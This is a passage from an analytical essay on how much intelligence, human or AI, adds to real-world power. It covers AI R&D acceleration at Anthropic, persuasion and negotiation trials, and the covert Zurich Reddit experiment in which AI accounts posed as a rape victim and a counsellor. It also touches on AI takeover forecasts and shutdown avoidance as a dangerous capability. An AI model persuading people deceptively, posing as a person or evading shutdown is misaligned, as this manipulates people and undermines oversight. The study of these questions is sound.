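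In both mathematics and hacking, researchers can tell whether the AI has succeeded by checking whether the proof is valid or whether the AI controls the network. Success is harder to judge in business strategy, where results may take years to appear, and in persuasion and bargaining, which depend on how other people respond. The AI results are strong evidence that greater capability is useful for hard problems with checkable answers, but models may do well on these problems partly because they can practise them millions of times and get a reliable mark each time.

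### Evidence that companies keep secret

The companies that build AI could remove several of these confounders, because they know what each model was trained on and can train new models as needed. They also see how better models affect their own work. One of them may already have run the experiment that outsiders want, but outsiders can't see the results.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration,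 but considered this very uncertain.

The estimate depends partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or because it tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

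Readers can't judge how well the other evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, and it described the kinds of material removed. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

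Some of the evidence companies publish is weak. Anthropic had earlier supported a judgement about risk with a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little because of its small sample and question framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged this even for tasks they had just finished.

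A company's wording can also hide how close a result is to a threshold. Anthropic used a twofold speed-up of its research from AI as a warning threshold, and its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed the threshold.

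## Experiments on persuasion and negotiation

Much of what people want to get done requires other people's agreement, unlike proving a theorem or breaking into a network. George thought machines would be weakest at these tasks. In *against intelligence*, he argued that people understand one another by simulation. Someone who wants to impress Joe tries to think like Joe, using a brain that works much as Joe's does, and gets an answer in seconds with almost no energy. A computer doesn't have a similar brain to use, and George pointed out that nobody could yet run even a crude simulation of a worm's few dozen neurons. He concluded that understanding people might take too much computation for any machine, however intelligent.

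A commenter doubted that persuasion takes anything so elaborate. People had opened up to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned their statements into questions, so the commenter thought they would probably open up to an AI that had studied ELIZA and practised talking to people. The commenter added that such an AI could hold millions of personalised phone calls at once. George replied that mass calling no longer works because everyone is already doing it.

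### Whether persuaders need to model the listener

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether a persuader has to work out what is in the listener's mind. The listener starts out preferring proposal C, and the persuader tries to win them over to proposal A. Each of the three proposals affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener is missing four. Revealing two of the missing facts will move the listener to A, but revealing all four will move them to B. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and wants, and then reveal only the facts that favor A.

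At first the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, offered no other information and always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned preferences. In later experiments the listeners were people, with either assigned preferences or their own. The table compares human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Listener | Could the persuader see what the listener knew and wanted? | Success of o3 | Success of people |
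|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 65 percent | 22 percent |
| Program | No | 6 percent | 29 percent |
| Person with assigned preferences | Yes | 66 percent | 35 percent |
| Person with assigned preferences | No | 51 percent | 34 percent |
| Person with their own preferences | Yes | 94 percent | 54 percent |
| Person with their own preferences | No | 43 percent | 37 percent |

When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed twice as many facts. When the listener was a person, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even though it asked hardly any questions. People often volunteered what they wanted, and they seemed willing to accept the persuader's proposal if they had nothing to lose by it. In games where the human listeners had assigned preferences and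 o3 was shown nothing about them, it persuaded 51 percent of the listeners. The same facts would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of those games.

The experiments with people were small, partly because the researchers excluded about 60 percent of the games. In most of the excluded games, the listener hadn't started with the proposal that suited them best. The 94 percent figure represents 17 of 18 games. o3's failure with the program could also mean that it was bad at planning several steps ahead, rather than at understanding minds, and newer models may do better. Still, George's argument assumes that persuasion depends on simulating the listener, and o3 persuaded people while showing little sign of doing so.

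Trials of tailored messages also suggest that knowing the listener matters less than George thought. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored using information about each reader were not significantly more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger trial, found that using personal details such as age, gender and political party added only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. But a spouse or an old friend knows far more about a person and might make better use of it.

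### Larger models and training to persuade

If intelligence makes a persuader more effective, more capable models should change more minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues. They then asked 25,982 Americans for their opinions, most of them after reading a message. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The gain from a larger model followed a logarithm:

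*extra points = 1.26 × ln(size of the larger model / size of the smaller one)*

Doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points, whether the model was small or large. Each further gain of 0.9 points therefore requires adding about twice as many parameters as the previous one.

The researchers had given all the open models the same final training, which removes a common confounder. But larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference, and the best models already had perfect scores on both. This suggests that extra intelligence adds little to a short political message once the writer can do both. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, explicitly covers people who see one message once.

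In a 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Talking with a model moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with another 1.6 points of opinion change. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. On the trend for computing, adding 3.5 points would take more than a hundredfold increase.

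The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and sent that reply. With this method, a small model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. That made it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions, a much larger and more expensive model. A model's persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to its general intelligence.

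The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27 percent better than just telling the model to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values worked worse than the plain instruction. However, when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to have made it persuasive, because explicitly telling another model to invent information brought no significant gain.

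### AI against paid human persuaders

Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the available studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and estimated the gap at only 0.02 standard deviations. But the results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation, and many of the human persuaders in such studies have had little reason to try hard.

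In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a partner who argued for one of the answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for successful persuasion. The researchers chose at random whether the partner argued for the correct answer, so quiz takers would have chosen the partner's answer about 50 percent of the time if the partner had no influence. They chose it 60 percent of the time when the partner was a person and 68 percent when it was Claude. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall.

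People who took a quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. Scores rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the correct answers and fell to 55 percent when it argued for wrong ones. Claude also wrote about five times as many words as human persuaders, in a more confident style, so its advantage over them may not have come from better reasoning.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who mostly discussed British policy. Prizes for the best persuaders went up to £1,000. The table shows how much opinions changed compared with a chat about a topic unrelated to politics.

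| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a coach | 9.7 points |
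| AI models | Instructions to use information | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54 percent more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI's average.

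The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

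The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more in the time available, an advantage of speed rather than deeper thought. The limit made the AI's replies both slower and shorter, so we can't tell which change mattered more. The researchers had also disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, which stopped the debaters from using prepared answers. A weaker model slowed to the same pace might have done much worse than the debaters. To measure the value of intelligence here, researchers would need to compare weaker and stronger models that all send 50-word replies after 90 seconds.

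The AI also did better when money was involved. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence. The researchers didn't slow the AI down in this trial, so its advantage may again have come from speed.

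### Agents that bargain for people

A negotiated price is a clearer measure of success than a change of opinion. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without human help. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

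Employees completed about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was 12 or 13 percent of the average price of about $20. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

Random assignment means the gap can't come from Opus having had richer owners or better goods. Speed probably didn't matter much either, since the system chose whose turn it was. But the two models differ in training as well as general ability, so the trial measured the value of a better model rather than the value of intelligence alone. Anthropic mentions an earlier study of model size and negotiation that reached similar conclusions.

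The result contrasts with the Vanderbilt tin negotiations, where business students with higher test scores got no better prices. This may be because Haiku and Opus differ more in ability than the students did. How people told their agents to bargain made less difference. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for sellers who had asked for more to begin with.

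Employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as employees with Opus rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the value of the better model.

The better prices also came at the other side's expense, so if everyone switched to Opus, the price advantages would cancel out and only the extra deals could leave the group better off. The participants were colleagues trading spare possessions with $100 each. A company negotiating a merger would have lawyers, secrets and much more reason to mislead the other side.

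### What researchers may not test

The usual ban on deliberately harming participants is especially restrictive in research on influence, because the harm may be what the researcher wants to measure. Researchers cannot test whether an AI can talk people out of their savings, or patients out of their treatment, without risking that it succeeds. People who are very lonely, confused or suicidal may be the easiest to influence, so they are the people researchers most need to protect. Researchers also could not plant a damaging false belief and leave it in place for ten years to study its effects.

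Requiring consent can also skew the results. People who know that a stranger will try to change their minds may argue back more than usual, or may be more open-minded because they volunteered. The trials described above withheld some information from participants, such as whether their partner was a person or an AI, but the participants had agreed to take part in research. Researchers can't get that agreement first if they want to measure how well covert persuasion works on people who don't suspect it.

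Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to answer that question on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Neither the forum's members nor its moderators knew. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also tailored some arguments using information about individual members.

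The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argue that telling members about the study would have made it impossible, that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Critics objected to the lack of consent and the false identities, and warned that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators said they often helped researchers who asked first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on members.

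404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging", but that its recommendations were not binding. Swissinfo reports that the committee had advised telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The university said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. Yet according to the moderators, the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

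The university first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts and their comments.

A draft that had already circulated claimed, according to iAfrica, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often members awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed view. The AI accounts earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. This result would have been hard to interpret even if the researchers had published it. Ordinary members choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so they aren't a fair comparison group. An account that falsely claims to belong to a rape victim also gains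 authority that has nothing to do with the model's intelligence.

Researchers restrict some data even when participants have agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 sample conversations from the 2026 trial against debaters. The rest often contain personal information, and someone could combine them with the data on participants' changes in opinion to train a more persuasive AI.

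### From changed opinions to real influence

The effects in the permitted trials mostly wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity trial received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

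Moving someone a point on a scale of agreement doesn't necessarily change their vote, and few people will spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a machine unless they are paid. Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign persuades 2 percent of voters to have such a conversation, and that this permanently changes the votes of 2 percent of them. The campaign would gain 4 votes in every 10,000. That could decide a very close election, but doubling the number of people reached would help just as much as doubling the machine's persuasiveness.

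Institutions are even harder to influence, because changing one person's mind is rarely enough. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* argues that in war the greatest source of friction is other people, including those on one's own side, as Vladimir Putin's failures illustrate. A minister who agrees with an AI still has to convince colleagues, officials and voters, some of whom will have advisers, or AIs, arguing the opposite. In the trials, each listener heard from only one persuader. Researchers could not test influence on a parliament by randomly assigning AI lobbyists to half its members and observing which laws they passed.

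On the other hand, an adviser doesn't have to succeed in a single conversation. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. An AI that advised the same official every day could build trust, but the official would also have more chances to notice when it was wrong. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question, and that people followed its advice less often after they had confidently rejected a wrong answer it had argued for.

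## The parts of the question that cannot be tested

If an AI advised the same official every day for ten years, researchers could find out how much influence it gained, but they would have to wait ten years. Some questions about the value of intelligence are quicker to answer, and others are beyond the reach of any experiment. George treated them alike when he said that the topic breaks up into a thousand subproblems, which might take experiments nobody could ever run. They belong in four different classes:

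| Class | Example | What would move it to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now | Do applicants with higher test scores do better work at a large company? | If applicants used AI to answer the test, their scores would mean little |
| Testable but forbidden | How much more of people's savings could a better AI talk them out of? | A natural experiment, such as criminals suddenly losing access to one model |
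| Testable only by waiting | Do children whose parents chose them as embryos for high predicted intelligence earn more at 40? | An early measure that reliably predicted earnings at 40 |
| Not testable | Would Richard Trevithick have died rich if he had had ten more IQ points? | Nothing, though researchers could study a group of similar inventors instead |

Whether a question can be tested can change over time. In 2019 George thought that nobody could test a superhuman AI, but mathematicians can now check AI proofs that no human had found. The Bucharest trial made a testable question untestable, because its results made it unethical to repeat the trial.

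Researchers also wouldn't need to test all thousand combinations of the ideal experiment's ten starting levels, twenty kinds of work and five sizes of treated group. If each of these shifted the gain by a fixed amount, researchers could predict every result from 33 numbers: one baseline and 9, 19 and 4 adjustments to it. Real effects don't simply add up, since a higher starting level may matter a lot in mathematics and hardly at all in work that mostly involves waiting. But researchers could run a few dozen combinations and check how well the results predicted a few more.

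### A life that happened once

Even the ideal experiment could not answer the question about Trevithick, because it would give only an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 inventors succeed, and that 30 out of 100 similar inventors succeed when an experimenter gives them ten extra IQ points. This result would not show whether a particular inventor who failed without the extra points would have succeeded with them.

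At least 10 of the 80 inventors who failed without the points would have succeeded with them, because otherwise the other group could not have reached 30 successes. At most 30 would have, and only if all 20 who succeeded without the points would have failed with them. So if we know nothing else about an inventor who failed, the chance that he would have succeeded with the points is between 12.5 and 37.5 percent. It is exactly 12.5 percent if extra intelligence never causes an inventor to fail. A larger trial would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same inventor both with and without the points.

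The value of intelligence is even harder to measure for political leaders, because there is rarely a group of similar people to average over. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but they doubted anyone could know how. Ten extra IQ points at birth would also have changed a leader's schooling, friends and opponents, and perhaps kept him out of politics. Whether Donald Trump would achieve more with ten more points is a meaningful question, but the best available evidence is an average for other people, such as Swedish chief executives.

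### Extending the trend beyond people

Estimating the value of superhuman intelligence requires extending a trend beyond the most intelligent people. The IQ scale is little help because it only ranks people. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

Suppose we ignore this and keep adding steps of 15 points. The table shows three invented curves for success, all starting at 100 for someone with an IQ of 85. On the first curve, every step adds the same amount. On the second, each gain is 10 percent smaller than the one before, and on the third it is 10 percent larger.

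| Steps above an IQ of 85 | Constant gains | Shrinking gains | Growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (IQ 115) | 120 | 122 | 118 |
| 4 (IQ 145) | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 14 | 240 | 189 | 341 |
| 40 | 500 | 213 | 3,906 |

Up to an IQ of 145, the curves are at most about 4 points apart, a difference that ordinary noise in the data could easily hide. Forty steps up, the highest prediction is 18 times the lowest. Better data on very intelligent people would help us choose between the curves, but the curve that fits people might not fit machines.

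Kaj Sotala took a different approach in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and asked what stops human experts from doing better. Experts become good in fields where they repeat similar tasks and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges do well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts do badly, partly because an analyst may never learn whether a judgement was correct.

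Greater intelligence can't supply feedback that doesn't exist, but Sotala thought it could reduce other limits. When experts imagine how a situation will develop, they usually consider only about three causes and six steps, perhaps because people can't hold more in mind at once. A machine could consider many more. Fields can also become more predictable as people learn about them. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before meteorologists had good theories.

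Biology is another reason to expect some room for useful intelligence above the human level. The width of the birth canal, the energy that brains use and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence. None of these limits is related to the point at which more intelligence stops being useful, so it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly there.

Sotala found no meaningful upper limit on what AI could do, and only trivial physical limits on how quickly it could surpass people. He therefore considered it plausible that AI could become a dominant power within days or weeks. But this was plausible because so little evidence bears on it either way, which doesn't make it likely. One part of his argument has since had a rough test. AI systems can now take in far more text at once than a person can, yet in 2026 the best ones had only matched professional forecasters.

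### Humans and other animals

Yudkowsky thinks that comparing people with one another misses most of what intelligence does. In a passage that a commenter quoted under *against intelligence*, he argues that people who credit success to charm rather than intelligence are comparing only humans, who all have the kind of brain that makes charm possible. Chimpanzees don't have that kind of brain, and few of them run companies. Guns and money also depend on intelligence, even though they may seem more powerful than it. Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and no other animal could have guessed that their descendants would drive tanks. Yudkowsky describes the whole range from village idiot to Einstein as a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. A machine far outside that dot might have powers that we could never infer from the differences among people.

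George replied that more of a useful trait isn't always better. Bears do well by being strong and eating almost anything, but that doesn't mean a bear three times the size would do better. He argued that if evolution hasn't produced a better version of a trait, the trait is probably already near its best. This is reasonable for animals, because bigger brains need more food and make birth more difficult, but it doesn't apply to computers, which have different constraints.

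The writer David Chapman raises a more serious objection, arguing that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture let each generation build on what earlier generations learned. Innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the industrial revolution either.

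Chapman underrates early humans, who had fire and spears and had spread across most of the world before anyone farmed. Many large animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although changes in climate may have contributed. But he is right that people with much the same brains achieved far more in 2000 than their ancestors did 20,000 years earlier, so brains alone can't explain human achievement.

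It may not make sense to ask how much of human power comes from brains and how much from culture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chimpanzees have a power of 1 by themselves and 2 if humans raise them, while humans have a power of 3 without an inherited culture and 1,000 with one. Adding culture to humans raises their power from 3 to 1,000, which suggests that nearly all of it comes from culture. Replacing the chimpanzees in a human home with human children raises power from 2 to 1,000, which suggests that nearly all of it comes from brains. Both calculations are correct, because brains and culture each add little without the other. An AI that has read most of what people have written already has much of the culture, so we can't tell from Chapman's argument how much power it would gain by thinking better.

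Brain size doesn't answer the question either. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky doesn't treat this as a measure of how intelligence grows with size. He thinks our ancestors' brains grew because extra brain tissue became more useful for survival, probably thanks to better wiring.

Even if human success came mostly from our brains, humans are only one case. They also have skilled hands, speech and long childhoods, and a single success can't show which of these mattered. Humans also had to survive to be able to judge the case at all. Suppose nine out of ten intelligent species destroy themselves within 300,000 years. Members of the tenth would see an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if intelligence were perfectly safe.

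### Survival as the yardstick

Humans also chose the standard that ranks them first. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) objects that we judge species by their technology and their control of the environment, which intelligence is good at producing, and suggests judging them by how long they last instead. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and cyanobacteria (microbes that live by photosynthesis) for roughly 3 billion.

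Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, animals were more likely to survive if they were small, ate many kinds of food, or lived in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains mainly afterwards, as they spread into places the dinosaurs had left empty. Individual birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period, but mammal species with large brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies and few young. Humans have also invented nuclear weapons, which could threaten their own survival. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain and could be negative.

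The comparison of ages is unfair, because horseshoe crabs are a whole branch of the tree of life and *Homo sapiens* is one species. No living species of horseshoe crab is anywhere near 450 million years old. A typical mammal species lasts a million years or so, and humans are less than a third of the way through that. If we compare branches, humans belong to the vertebrates, which are older than the sharks that Klotz also cites. We can give humans almost any age by choosing which branch to count. Klotz also admits that we notice the simple lineages that survived and forget the many that didn't. Trilobites, for example, weren't intelligent and went extinct.

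The mass extinctions are also weak evidence. No animal 66 million years ago could have understood what an asteroid was, so the impact can show only whether somewhat larger brains helped animals survive, not whether general intelligence would have. Palaeontologists don't list brain size among the traits that helped animals survive, which Klotz finds telling. But researchers have to test a trait before it can be listed, so the absence of brain size may only mean that they haven't tested it.

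Persistence is no more neutral than technology as a yardstick for comparing species, because it tends to favour organisms that change little. Klotz calls it neutral because it applies to every species, however clever, but so do other yardsticks that give different results. Blue whales rank first by body weight and plants by total mass, and insects have about 200 times as many species as mammals. By population growth over the past 70,000 years, humans rank far above any other large animal, having gone from perhaps a few hundred thousand to more than eight billion. Persistence is also a poor measure of getting things done. A Japanese inn that opened in 705 has outlasted almost every other business in the world, but Toyota has had more effect on the economy.

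Klotz's point about nuclear weapons doesn't depend on which measure we use. A species that can build them can destroy itself with them, and any estimate of the value of intelligence that leaves this out is too high. But Klotz goes too far in suggesting that only intelligence creates such dangers. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them.

Klotz says that another 100 million years of human survival would begin to count as meaningful evidence for the value of intelligence, and that extinction within a few thousand years would be clear evidence against it. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record the result. Finding another technological civilisation, alive or dead, would give us a second example much sooner.

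### Looking for evidence that would change minds

People have to decide what to do about AI long before these parts of the question can be tested. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a way to use the little evidence there is. Each side would write down a formula for how much improvement a given amount of thinking produces, work out what the formula implies about the past, and drop it if that doesn't match what happened.

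In one pessimistic formula, the improvement is the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains 6.908 units. If it adds those to its effort and tries again, it gains 6.915, so self-improvement soon stalls. Yudkowsky thinks that human evolution counts against this formula. If each advance took ten times as much effort as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, but it didn't. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it assumes that the two advances were about equally large, though nobody knows how to measure their size.

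Yudkowsky expected this method to give crude answers to a few questions and to show that others could not be answered. He thought the arrival date of human-level AI was unanswerable, writing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He did hope to learn something about how fast an AI near the human level would improve itself. METR has since estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models with AI's help, so researchers no longer have to rely entirely on mathematical models and the fossil record to study the speed of self-improvement.

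The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an attempt to find evidence that would bring opponents closer together. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and arguing. Over that time, the median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

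Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would think better than humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. So a good part of their dispute was about what intelligence can achieve, and it rested partly on the comparison between species.

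The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. The institute gives the example of a worried participant who starts at 25 percent and thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening. She would lower her forecast to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't:

*0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25*

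The average of the forecasts a forecaster might later hold has to equal her present forecast, because if she expected to end up lower, she should lower it now. A good crux is therefore a question whose answer would move her forecast a long way in one direction or the other. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether an evaluator such as METR would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

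Opponents may do better when they carry out research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

One part of the dispute is whether AI systems that improve AI software would set off an accelerating process, and some AI researchers have proposed experiments to test this. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each round of improvement can speed up the next. If efficiency less than doubles, the process slows down. Some existing estimates put the gain above double and others below, partly because they rely on rough measures of effort, such as the number of published papers. A company could instead randomly assign its research teams different amounts of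 computing power and compare what they discover, but few companies could afford to repeat this with the largest models. The usual calculations also treat better AI as if it were more researchers, and nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as clever achieves as much as two.

### What weak assumptions can rule out

When evidence can't give us a single answer, it may still give us a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star and that two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6. If you had to give one number, you might choose the midpoint, about 42 percent, but this would hide how much you could learn by looking at the other three sides.

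The economist Charles Manski developed similar bounds for causal effects. In an invented town, 300 of the 500 adults who score high on an intelligence test have savings, as do 200 of the 500 who score low. If everyone had scored high, between 300 and 800 adults would have savings, depending on how many of the low scorers would have saved. If everyone had scored low, between 200 and 700 would. So raising the whole town from low scores to high ones could reduce the number of savers by as many as 400 or increase it by as many as 600.

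That range is too wide to be useful, but two modest assumptions narrow it. If higher intelligence never stops anyone from saving, the change can't be negative. If high scorers also have other advantages, such as richer families, the gap between the groups reflects those advantages as well as intelligence. The gap is 20 percentage points, so intelligence can account for at most 200 extra savers in the town. This narrows the range to between 0 and 200 without an experiment. Either assumption could be wrong, since a clever person might give up a good salary to write poetry, and a noisy test would make the gap too small. But anyone who claims a larger effect has to explain which assumption is wrong.

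Bounds on superhuman AI need bolder assumptions. Economists often combine two inputs, here thinking and computing, with this formula:

*speed of progress = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Both inputs, thinking and computing, start at 1. If ρ (rho) is negative, neither can fully replace the other, and even unlimited thinking without more computing can make progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30 times. The limit would be about 1,000 if ρ were −0.1, but only 2 if it were −1. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of computing would help estimate ρ, at least for human researchers and today's AI.

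Yudkowsky doubts that we can reliably set limits on what something smarter than us could do, because it will look for opportunities we haven't thought of. He recognises that this argument is uncomfortable, since nobody could refute it even if no such opportunities existed. Some limits still hold, though. Even a superintelligence couldn't be sure of finding the chemist's one bad ingredient among 1,024 in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, although it might invent a test with more than two possible results.
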